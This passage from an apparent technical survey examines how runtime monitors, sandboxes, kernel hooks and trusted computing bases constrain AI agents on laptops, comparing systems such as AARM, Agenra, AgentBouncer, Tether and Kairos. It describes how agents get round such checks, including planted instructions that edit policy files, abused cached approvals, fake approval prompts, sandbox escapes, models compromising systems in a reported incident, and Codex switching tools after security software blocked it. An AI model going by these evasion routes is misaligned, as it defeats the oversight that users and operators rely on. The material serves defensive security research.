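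Labels also introduce errors, because system calls don't show what a program did with the data it read. If a process reads a file and then sends anything over the network, Tether treats that as an upload of the file. It would count our script as uploading forty invoices even if the script only requested the dollar rate. If the invoices were labelled sensitive, Tether would refuse the request unless the policy had approved the exchange-rate service. The agent could also avoid the problem by fetching the rates before it opened any invoice, but it would have to know that the order mattered.

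Similar mistakes occurred in tests. Searching a folder with `grep -r` opens every file in it, so Tether treated agents as having read secrets in those files even when the search results didn't include them. In *AgentBouncer*, `ls`, which lists files, was a common cause of wrong denials. It opens `/etc/passwd`, a system file with a suspicious name, to turn user numbers into user names. Denying this did no damage, since `ls` prints the numbers instead. Attacks also got through because the monitor could detect when a program wrote to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts, but not what the program wrote. Of the 20 attacks of this kind, 5 succeeded.

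### How AARM compares trust

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposed an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. The specification, from February 2026, compares four ways to build one. Two are the gateway and the kernel hook. The others are SDK instrumentation, meaning checking code inside the agent's own program, and vendor integration, in which the company that hosts an agent lets customers attach their own policy to it. These are Errico's ratings:

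| Type | What the deploying organisation controls | Resistance to bypass | Visibility of what an action means | Access to session context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Network | High | High | Limited |
| SDK instrumentation | Agent's code | Medium | Very high | Full |
| Kernel hooks | Host machine | Very high | Low | None |
| Vendor integration | Policy only | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor |

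The ratings are judgements, and the gateway's "high" may not hold on an endpoint. Errico bases it on a network that routes all tool traffic through the gateway, and lists shell commands, local files and direct web requests among the things a gateway doesn't cover. The invoice script works entirely through those paths. Errico also calls the tool interface a natural chokepoint because actions must pass through it to have any effect. That is true of the command that starts the script, but not of anything the script does next.

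SDK instrumentation has access to the best information, including the user's original request and any reasoning the agent framework exposes. But it runs inside the program it is supposed to restrain, and Errico acknowledges that malicious code or a simple bug could let a tool call bypass it.

With vendor integration, the customer writes the rules but has to trust the vendor to check them on every path and to wait for the decision before acting. The specification requires both, but the customer has no obvious way to confirm either from outside.

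Kernel hooks get the highest rating for resistance, yet Errico says that no product may claim to conform to AARM with kernel hooks alone. The specification requires decisions that take the session into account, such as refusing an email to an outsider after the agent has read customer records. Errico thinks the kernel can enforce fixed prohibitions but can't detect that an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. Tether makes that connection from system calls and proxy records, though with some false alarms, which suggests that Errico is too pessimistic. The real limitation is that the kernel doesn't have the user's request, so it can't determine whether the user wanted the data sent.

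The four types include neither a virtual-machine boundary nor a general egress proxy. By Errico's criteria, a virtual-machine boundary would probably be at least as hard to bypass as kernel hooks, because an agent that took over the guest's kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. But like kernel hooks, it would reveal little about what the agent's actions mean.

### A proved check on tool calls

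Requests at a gateway are structured enough for formal proof. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that uses this structure to authorise tool calls through a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Before a task starts, the application declares what effects each tool has, how often the agent may cause each effect, and where certain arguments must come from. Both the user's list and the application's must permit every effect.

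In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Agenra allows the call only if the text came from the tool that removes private fields, the address came from a designated directory, and neither list has used up its one send. A failed attempt also counts toward the limit, so the agent can't send a second email by retrying.

Policies are easy to break when they limit how many times each permission can be used. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and the monitor uses the first permission that matches, checking the one for B before the one for A. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the remaining permission covers only A. The monitor will then block the legitimate deletion of B and allow a forbidden second deletion of A.

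Agenra can certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 revisions they had written, and it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified policy isn't necessarily safe, because the revision may also allow new sequences. For example, Agenra would certify a revision that raises Alice's limit from one email to two.

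The trials with live agents were small. Under fixed attacks, an unguarded agent based on the Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on Hermes did so in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, as did a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand. Task completion under attack fell to 5 of 20 for Qwen and 10 of 20 for Hermes with or without a guard, so the attacks seem to have caused the drop. In trials on GitHub tasks with three configurations of Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so Agenra could not improve the result. A workflow of three to five calls took a median of 1.27–3.04 milliseconds, up to about twice as long as with a Python version.

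The proofs assume, rather than establish, that all relevant actions pass through the monitor. They also assume that tools have only the effects their declarations list. In one test, a tool that could delete several items at once had declared fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The proofs also don't cover the Python code that carries requests to the Lean core, and its boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Agenra would therefore suit an agent that works only through declared tools. If it guarded the invoice agent's shell, it could correctly allow or deny the request to run `summarise.py` but couldn't control what the script did once it ran.

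### Checking system calls with a model

Checks below the tool layer can catch what a tool does after it starts. *AgentBouncer* offers the most direct evidence of how much this helps. It holds each relevant system call while a language model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, which narrows the semantic gap. This design also adds a language model to the components that users must trust.

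The test set combined 85 attack goals with ordinary bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal in four ways: instructions in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a repository whose tests ran the attack. Of these 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 10.59% against one protected by AgentBouncer. Without any attack, the protected agent completed 72.94% of its tasks and the unprotected one 71.47%. With protection, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and the cost of model calls rose by 38%, or $0.0036.

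Drift, a defence that compares tool calls with a plan, stopped none of the attacks that came from a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository. The calls looked normal because the harmful part happened inside them. Another defence, which judged tool calls using the classifier Llama Guard, let only 11.47% of the attacks succeed, but it did this by refusing most of what the agent tried. Even without an attack, the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks. Rules on tool calls can apparently block hidden attacks or leave the agent able to work, but neither of these defences did both.

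AgentSentinel, an earlier system, also watches what happens during a tool's execution, but it judges events after they occur and then kills the process responsible. By the time it acted, 24 attacks had already done all their damage and 37 more had done part of it.

Without its model, AgentBouncer allowed only the actions on a fixed list. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed just 8.24% of its tasks, mainly because the list didn't allow it to write to the repository. A more permissive list might have done better, but the result shows how hard it is to write one list in advance for all tasks, and why the designers used a model despite its weaknesses.

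### Remembered decisions

AgentBouncer could not send every decision to its model. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, which would have taken the model about 25.5 hours and cost $13. A list of 60 standing permissions handled most of them, and the system reused the model's earlier answers for many others. The model decided only 7.8 requests per task.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned about reusing stored decisions, which can outlast the permissions behind them. AgentBouncer avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it discards all stored decisions at the end of a run, and the user's task, which determines what is permissible, stays fixed during the run.

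The store identifies a script by its path, so if an attacker overwrites a script after the model approves it, the approval carries over to the new version. *AgentBouncer* argues that the altered script would still need to make new requests to cause harm, which the system would check. This is a fair answer as long as earlier approvals don't already cover those requests. Storing a fingerprint of the script's contents with the decision, and discarding the decision when the contents change, would address the problem more directly.

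Stored decisions also lose their context. The model considers which tool is making a request and why, but the store matches requests only by operation, resource, and whether the access is a read or a write. If the model allowed a summarising tool to read an invoice, a malicious tool could read the same invoice later in the run without the model evaluating the new request.

The riskiest shortcut lets the model extend an approval to everything under a folder or web address. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read of a file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, where Linux keeps information about the system. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a check. This is worse than relying on an out-of-date check, because the model had never checked that file.

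Stored decisions accounted for 2 of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer, and the setting involved only held the size of a memory reserve. That is a modest loss of security, given that the system would be unusable without stored decisions. But the attacks weren't designed to exploit them, and someone who knew how they worked could try to get a broad approval with a harmless request and then exploit it.

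### System calls as abstract actions

Tether analyzes the same low-level events more formally. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system and records the system calls. It then translates the calls into a sequence of abstract actions, which come in eleven kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and a policy engine written in Lean checks the sequence. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real system; otherwise it discards them. A proxy holds each outgoing request until the policy engine has cleared it.

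The translation lets people state rules in terms closer to their concerns and prove properties of those rules. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy in their experiments, including that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine. The proofs apply to abstract actions, so they hold in practice only if the translation misses nothing.

The tests used recordings of agents doing system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer attacks, 89.2%.

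Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted source file is malicious. In many other runs, which involve databases or background processes, Tether can block the activity but not follow it in detail. The researchers also refined the policy repeatedly against benchmark recordings, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar work.

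The tests replayed recordings, so they can't show how often an agent would have finished its task after a refusal. There is also no figure for the overhead, though Sistla and colleagues report that their tracing tool slowed the experiments enough that they recommend replacing it.

### Why holding an effect enforces more

Monitors that can only allow an action or stop the program face a theoretical limit. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider described such a monitor as a security automaton, a machine with a set of states that reads a program's actions one at a time. If the current state has a transition for the next action, the automaton allows the action and may change state. Otherwise, it stops the program. The policy "never open a connection after reading an invoice" needs only two states. The automaton starts in a state that permits connections and moves to one that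 doesn't when the program reads its first invoice.

This kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run violates a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Some sensible policies are not safety properties. Suppose the invoice agent can also make payments, and every payment must eventually have a receipt on file. The run "pay, file receipt" is acceptable, but "pay" alone is not. When the agent tries to pay, a security automaton can only allow the payment or stop the agent. Allowing the payment violates the policy if the agent then stops without filing a receipt, while stopping the agent prevents an acceptable run.

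*Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, describes a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without stopping the program and can insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold the payment and let the agent continue. When the agent files the receipt, the monitor releases the payment and then the receipt. If no receipt arrives, the payment is never made, while an acceptable run comes out unchanged.

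This works only if the agent can file the receipt before the payment goes through. If the receipt has to include a transaction number from the bank, the agent can't continue without it, and the monitor again has to decide immediately.

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos around this idea. In their example, an agent setting up a code repository reads instructions in a web guide to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code (unrelated to kernel hooks). Such scripts are often legitimate, so blocking them all would disrupt normal work, but this one comes from an untrusted page. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue on a copy of the files that includes the script. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. Kairos blocks the request, and a separate decision-maker, which can be a person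 or a language model, discards the script because of this attempt.

When a request would change something on a server, Kairos holds it at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply. Requests that fetch information need a decision before they go out, because the agent is waiting for the content. The exchange-rate lookup and a request that hides bank details in a web address both fetch information, so holding gives no extra time to tell them apart.

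On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 629 prompt-injection cases, Kairos reduced successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. In tests with GPT-4o mini against an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 8.8%. The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request, and the decision-maker's model calls increased token use by 17.7% on runs without attacks.

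A strict version of Kairos, which refused everything the real one would have held, completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, and any difference in the number of attacks it stopped was within normal variation. The strict version also lacked the decision-maker, so we can't use this comparison to separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of a second opinion.

The benchmarks also didn't test Kairos at the real boundary. Their tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that passed each tool call to Kairos as an event, with the tool's name and arguments. A deployed monitor would receive file operations and web requests instead, and would have to infer more. The scores are good evidence for Kairos's method of deciding, but little evidence of how well it handles the semantic gap.

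Holding effects can make longer tasks less likely to succeed, because later steps may depend on something that hasn't happened. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks in which the agent continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%. Kairos can discard the files but can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory, so it has to tell the agent when it refuses an effect that the agent has treated as complete.

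### Checking that every path has a hook

All these designs depend on the hooks being in the right places, and researchers have found ways to check this for the Linux kernel. The Linux Security Modules framework places hooks inside the kernel, next to the operations they guard. This is safer than checking a file's name when a system call arrives, because the name may refer to a different file by the time the kernel uses it. But this placement also spreads the hooks across a lot of code, where programmers can easily leave one out.

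Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger looked for missing authorization hooks in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002). CQUAL is a tool that attaches labels to the variables in a program. They labelled kernel objects, such as open files, "unchecked" until they had passed a hook and "checked" afterwards, and allowed functions that performed sensitive operations to accept only "checked" objects. CQUAL then searched the source code for any route by which an unchecked object could reach one of those functions, including routes that had never been run in testing or in use.

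One of the flaws involved file locking. A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel looked up the number, checked the file, and then looked up the number again before applying the lock. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock a file that no hook had approved.

The method relies on someone to list the sensitive operations, and finding a hook on every route to them doesn't show that each hook checks the right thing. It also needs source code before the analysis begins, which is possible for the kernel but not for scripts that an agent writes as it works, such as `summarise.py`. This is a strong reason to put the unavoidable check beneath the agent's code, in a layer that stays the same whatever the agent writes.

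Tether's translation of system calls has to be tested differently because Linux offers so many ways to move data. Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's conclusions with those labels. They also had an adversarial agent attack the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. The zero rate was measured on only ten tasks with one attacking model.

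## Protecting and verifying the checking mechanism

A check on every path achieves little if the agent can rewrite the check. Anderson's other two requirements are that the mechanism be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely. Both are hard to meet on an ordinary laptop because the mechanism depends on so much other software.

### What an endpoint agent's TCB contains

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB. If the system labels data to track where it goes, the labels and the code that updates them belong there too. The model stays outside, and so do most tools, apart from any component that enforcement relies on. For the invoice agent, running under kernel hooks and an egress proxy, the TCB would contain roughly the following:

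- the processor, the memory, and any device that can write to memory directly
- the firmware and boot loader that start the machine
- the kernel, its drivers, and every program with administrator rights
- the monitor, the proxy, and the key that lets the proxy decrypt traffic
- the policy file and any stored decisions
- the software that displays approval prompts and returns the user's answers

Most of these were on the laptop before the agent was installed, and nobody chose them with agents in mind. Anderson thought that a system not designed for security from the start had little chance of being made secure later.

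The agent may also attack the TCB directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires every interface the agent can reach to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must safely handle any system call from a hostile program.

A policy file that the agent can edit fails this test, as the attack on Amp showed. Planted instructions could make the agent add commands to the list that ran without approval, or add a server that the attacker controlled. Either change let unauthorised code run on the developer's machine even though the monitor was working correctly, because it was applying the attacker's policy. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edit.

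If the monitor runs inside the agent's own process, a plug-in that the agent loads could replace the function that checks tool calls with one that approves every call, because code in one process generally shares the same memory. Moving the monitor to a separate process prevents this, but only if the operating system stops the agent from altering the monitor's files or shutting it down.

### Why applications can't protect themselves

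In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency argued that applications in general depend on the operating system in this way. They rejected the assumption that applications could provide adequate security on top of the mainstream operating systems of the time.

They divided an application's access control into two parts. An enforcer intercepts the request, and a decider says whether to allow it. Malicious software can defeat this arrangement in several ways, and each calls for help from the operating system:

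| Attack | Example with an agent | What the operating system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the enforcer, the decider or the information they use | The agent edits the policy file | Mandatory controls |
| Change the rules using an authorised user's rights | A script the user runs adds a permission | Trusted path |
| Impersonate the decider | A fake policy service approves everything | Protected path between programs |
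| Go around the enforcer | A script opens its own network connection | Mandatory controls |

A policy is mandatory, in their sense, if only a policy administrator can change its rules and the security labels it uses, and discretionary if ordinary users can take part in setting them. Ordinary file permissions are discretionary because a user can, for example, make `bank.csv` readable by everyone. Any program running with that user's rights can do the same, even without the user's knowledge, so users can't solve the problem by setting their permissions correctly.

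Mandatory controls can also force data through a checkpoint, as AgentBouncer forces connections through its proxy. Loscocco and colleagues called this an assured pipeline if the controls also protect the checkpoint from alteration. A firewall rule alone would not provide that protection.

A trusted path lets a user interact directly with trusted software through a channel that no other program can imitate. The paper cites a demonstration in which a hostile applet, a small program loaded from a web page, copied a system dialog box perfectly and could have collected passwords or card numbers. Similarly, an AI agent that controls the screen could show the user a false approval prompt, and one that controls the mouse could click "Approve" on a real prompt. Human approval is therefore only as reliable as the path between the person and the monitor.

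Special hardware doesn't remove the need for these features. Loscocco and colleagues considered a cryptographic token, a device that performs operations with a secret key and never reveals the key. If the token can't identify which program is calling it, then once the user has activated it, any program on the machine may be able to use the key. They thought it would be impractical for the user to confirm every operation by hand. An agent on a laptop with an unlocked security key could likewise sign things in the user's name without learning the secret key.

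The argument shows that application checks need support from the layers below them, but the checks are still useful. Loscocco and colleagues said that some work better above the operating system, such as requiring a digital signature on each commercial transaction. Their complaint about mainstream systems is also dated. Linux now includes SELinux, a system of mandatory controls that grew out of the agency's research, and Android uses it to confine apps. Many desktops can already enforce a policy on the agent but lack a suitable one.

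On a personal computer, the user and the policy administrator may be the same person. Mandatory controls still help if the two roles are separate, because a program started in the user's ordinary role can't change the policy. This protection is lost if the user gives the agent the administrator's password.

### Secure boot, isolation and attestation

Mandatory controls are part of the operating system, so anyone who can replace the operating system can remove them. Computers use three mechanisms to make this harder.

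Secure boot controls which software starts. The processor begins with code that ordinary programs can't alter, and the firmware holds the public keys of approved software makers. Before running the boot loader, the firmware checks its digital signature. The boot loader does the same for the kernel, which can then check its drivers and the monitor. If an agent has altered one of these files on the disk, the signature no longer matches and the machine does not run the file.

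Virtualisation-based isolation protects a monitor once the machine is running. A hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, starts beneath the main kernel and reserves an area of memory that the main kernel can't change. A monitor in that area can survive if an agent takes over the main kernel. But if the monitor depends on the main kernel to report file reads, a compromised kernel can stop reporting them. Isolation therefore meets the requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof, but doesn't guarantee that the system invokes it on every access.

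Attestation lets another computer find out what has loaded. Before each component starts, the previous one computes its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and sends it to a security chip. The chip doesn't store the new fingerprint in place of the old value. It combines the two:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> followed by the component's fingerprint)

Here *R* is the value in the chip's register and *H* is the hash function. A later program can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so an altered kernel can't erase the evidence that it loaded. To check the laptop, a company's server sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with *R*, and the server compares *R* with the expected value. The random number prevents the laptop from reusing an old report.

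The server might then issue the agent's credentials only to laptops with the right monitor. But the report describes what loaded, so it would look the same even if an agent exploited a kernel flaw five minutes later. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* goes further, arguing that measuring one monolithic block of software "proves almost nothing useful" compared with measuring a component that has a specific role. This seems a little harsh, because knowing the exact kernel version lets a company refuse machines that lack a security update, but it is a fair warning against treating a valid report as evidence that the software is sound.

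None of these mechanisms is meant to overrule the device owner. On a typical PC, the owner can turn off secure boot, add new signing keys, disable the isolation, install a driver, or start a different operating system from a memory stick. Many phones give their owners less control. An employee with a managed laptop may be unable to do any of this, because the employer owns it.

Attestation lets a server detect such changes and refuse service. It can't protect files already on the laptop, and it can't constrain an owner who wants no oversight and whose agent needs nothing from the server.

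### The size of the kernel

Even if the right kernel has loaded and nobody has altered it, it may still have flaws. GCOS had no more than 300,000 instructions and was too large to analyze completely, and the Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of source code. If it had one exploitable flaw for every 100,000 lines, 30 million lines would contain 300.

Such flaws can survive for a long time. Red Hat reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude Code to find a vulnerability that had been in the Linux kernel for 23 years. Many people had read and tested that code in the meantime, so a kernel's age is poor evidence that its flaws are gone.

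The best-known kernel that meets Anderson's third requirement is seL4. It is a microkernel, so it keeps only a few essential functions in the privileged core and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Klein and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that its C code implements its specification. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct.

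According to the seL4 project, later work extended the proofs to show that, for some configurations, the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs also show that a program can't modify data without authorisation, interfere with other programs' access to resources, or learn their information without permission. These security properties hold only if the system is set up correctly. If a designer gives the agent write access to the monitor's memory, the kernel will allow the agent to overwrite the monitor.

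seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. Several of the assumptions are awkward for a laptop:

| Assumption | Difficulty on a laptop |
|---|---|
| The hardware follows its specification and nobody has tampered with it | The owner carries the machine around, and processors have had serious design flaws |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | This code sets up the state in which the proof begins |
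| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM) are correct | The agent's requests enter the kernel through such code |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Storage, graphics and network devices commonly do this |
| Timing channels are outside the confidentiality proof | An agent might leak information through them |

The hardware assumption has failed before. In a mailing-list reply, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown. Those flaws arose because processors behaved differently from people's models of them.

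Still, seL4 reports no functional correctness defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, despite continual testing and use. Defects did turn up in code that the proofs don't cover, including the versions for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation features. Those are the versions someone would want on an Intel laptop running Windows or Linux as a guest.

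Some defects also affected verified configurations. The release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 describe a flaw that could crash the kernel during cache maintenance, a function the proof had assumed to be correct. The proof was still valid because it didn't cover the part that failed, so its list of assumptions is a good place to look for possible defects.

Verifying a mainstream kernel in the same way would be very expensive. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, discusses a cost that grows with the square of the system's size. A system of 30 million lines, 3,000 times the size of seL4's verified code, would then cost 9 million times as much to verify. Dividing it into 3,000 equal modules could in theory reduce this to 3,000 times as much, but Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic because the modules would need more specification in total. AI systems have become much better at writing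 proofs, which may lower the cost of each step, but they would still need a precise statement of what every part of the kernel should do.

A more practical design would run the ordinary operating system, with the agent inside it, as an isolated guest on a small verified kernel, and place the monitor outside the guest. The guest's millions of lines of code would then be outside the trusted computing base for any policy about what crosses the guest's boundary, though not for policies about what happens inside, such as which of the user's documents the agent may read, unless those documents also moved outside the guest.

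### Language models inside the TCB

Because of the semantic gap, designers are tempted to use a language model as the monitor, as AgentBouncer does. Christodorescu and colleagues say that this makes the trusted computing base (TCB) probabilistic. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that stops the processor from running data as code. Operating systems can build memory defences on the bit because it works every time. Doing so would be hard if the bit only usually worked.

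Cryptography also relies on probability, so probability can't be the whole objection. An attacker might guess a secret key, but a random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so even a billion billion guesses would have a negligible chance of finding it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts guarantees of this kind because they rest on mathematical problems that researchers have good reason to think are hard. A language model's measured error rate has no comparable basis, because an attacker can search for the requests that the model gets wrong.

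Christodorescu and colleagues note that models work in continuous spaces, where an attacker can use optimisation to search efficiently for an input that looks harmless but causes the wrong decision. Models are also harder to verify. A conventional monitor has a specification of which actions to allow after which histories, and a verifier can compare the code with it. Nobody has written such a specification for "block anything the user wouldn't want", so a verifier has nothing precise to prove.

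This matters more when the model can grant access that nothing else would block, as in AgentBouncer, because the model is then part of the TCB and its mistakes become policy violations. If fixed rules set an outer limit and the model can only add refusals, its mistakes can't take the agent past that limit. The model is then outside the TCB for those rules, but still inside it for the finer judgements it makes within them. Claude Code's auto mode inside a sandbox is closer to this second arrangement.

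Other reliable signals can help constrain the model. Christodorescu and colleagues mention SkillFence, a defence for voice assistants that uses a user's browsing history and installed apps to correct misunderstandings of what the user said. They still suspect that provable defences built on a probabilistic TCB may be impossible.

### Whether capable agents will escape anyway

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the effort futile, because a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw somewhere in the TCB, however carefully people place the checks. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a shared service left requests unmediated, and OpenAI's models compromised systems at both companies (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

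Ordinary sandboxes also look weaker than they did. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experimenter who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because it exposes too many features that the agent can attack. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which the cryptographer Matthew Green raises the possibility that agents in separate sandboxes could pass harmful instructions to one another through shared documents or messages. Sandboxing each agent would not prevent this if the policy treated the shared document as harmless.

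*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the July incident shows that containment was implemented incompletely, not that it is inherently ineffective. Complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow had all failed, and designers need to apply them across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. The paper adds that explicit policies, unlike a model's good behaviour, let people explain each decision by pointing to a rule. People can also check the rules and the enforcement code against a specification instead of only trying known attacks.

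The reply explains that incident convincingly, but it is too weak as a general answer to the sceptic, because one could say the same after any escape. If a complete implementation is one with no unauthorised path, every escape shows by definition that the implementation was incomplete. The sceptic doubts that anyone can complete an implementation on a system with tens of millions of lines of code. The paper concedes that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. An endpoint's operating system fits that description well.

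The advantages of explicit policies also depend on correct enforcement, since an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can bypass the rules. Anderson noted that fixing every flaw a team of testers has found gives no assurance that they found them all.

The reply is much stronger for small systems. According to a passage that a reader reproduced under Schneier's post, the experimenter also tried Firecracker, a virtualisation program built to expose as little as possible. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, although the experimenter thought it might have with more time. This is only one experiment, but the result is what we would expect if the number of reachable features matters more than the agent's capability alone.

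AI can help the defenders of small systems too. The seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in a 2026 release, all in code that the proofs don't cover. Defenders might eventually examine every line of a kernel that size. Defenders of a mainstream kernel have to keep checking new code as it is added, while an agent needs only one flaw that it can reach.

The sceptic's argument is also about the most capable agents, but most known failures required much less capability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, none of which depended on breaking an operating system's kernel. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes another failure, in which an agent's permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Better enforcement and narrower permissions would prevent failures like these even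 on a laptop with a flawed kernel.

An ordinary endpoint can't currently provide the assurance Anderson wanted against an agent skilled enough to attack the kernel. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and observes that the potential damage grows with the agent's access. A tamper-resistant monitor reduces the likelihood of a failure. If the monitor fails, the damage depends on which files and credentials the agent can reach, and on most laptops it can reach everything the user can.

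## Agents that run with the user's own permissions

An agent on a laptop can usually reach everything its user can, because ordinary operating systems grant rights to accounts and the agent runs in the user's account. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. To read a file on Unix, a program calls `open()` with the file's name and presents no credentials. The kernel allows or refuses the request depending on whether the account may read the file.

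Miller and colleagues traced the problem to access lists, which record who may use each file. Keeping the names on those lists up to date is manageable for user accounts, which rarely change, but very hard for running programs, which start and stop all the time. Most systems therefore treat every program a person starts as that person. This works tolerably when programs do roughly what the user has just told them to, but much less well for an agent that decides for itself which of the user's files to open.

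Ambient authority also lets outsiders use the user's permissions. In an example that Miller and colleagues discuss, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file called BILL. A user without that permission could name BILL as the file for the compiler's output, and the compiler would overwrite the billing records. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. An agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice is also a confused deputy, because it uses its user's authority to do what a stranger wants.

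### Which checks remain

It is slightly inaccurate to say that the operating system can't tell the agent from the user. The kernel gives each process a number and records which process started it, but ordinary file permissions ignore this information. Other checks lose their force to different degrees:

| Check | Effect on an agent in the user's account |
|---|---|
| File permissions | Protect other people's accounts, but not the user's own files |
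| Stored passwords and keys | Often available to any program in the account |
| Login at a remote service | Succeeds if the agent uses the user's session or token, though the service's own limits still apply |
| Administrator rights | Still needed for changes to the system, unless the user grants them |
| Mandatory controls | Apply only if someone has written a policy that covers the agent |
| Endpoint detection software | Can still block behaviour that looks like an attack |

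The last row refers to endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do on a device and blocks patterns associated with intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes what one such product blocked on Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Measured by machines affected, 56.2% of the blocks on agents' activity involved access to credentials. In one example, a browser-automation skill used by Claude Code asked Windows to decrypt secrets saved by the browser. Windows does this for programs running in the user's account, so the account check did not prevent it, but the EDR software has a rule against it.

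In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. The software blocked several attempts, so Codex switched to a different tool, which the software also blocked. The installer came from Python's official site, and the agent was apparently just trying to finish its task.

EDR software can still check an agent that has all of its user's permissions, partly because it takes into account which program started which. But it assesses requests by how closely they resemble attacks, without information about what the user wanted. Sophos thought the browser decryption was almost certainly harmless, and it has adjusted one old rule because agents kept triggering it. The percentages are shares of all blocks, so they don't show how often agents do such things or how much the software missed.

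### The sandbox around Claude Code

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic, users began to tire of the prompts within weeks. The company then added a sandbox for shell commands, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Both use the operating system to restrict a process more tightly than the user's account permissions do. The restrictions also apply to every process that a command starts, so they would cover the invoice script, `summarise.py`.

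Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, describes a sandbox with two layers. The file layer lets commands write only to the working folder, a temporary folder, and any others the user adds. The network layer lets commands reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each destination against a list of approved ones that starts empty. If the script tried to fetch exchange rates, the user would normally have to approve that server first.

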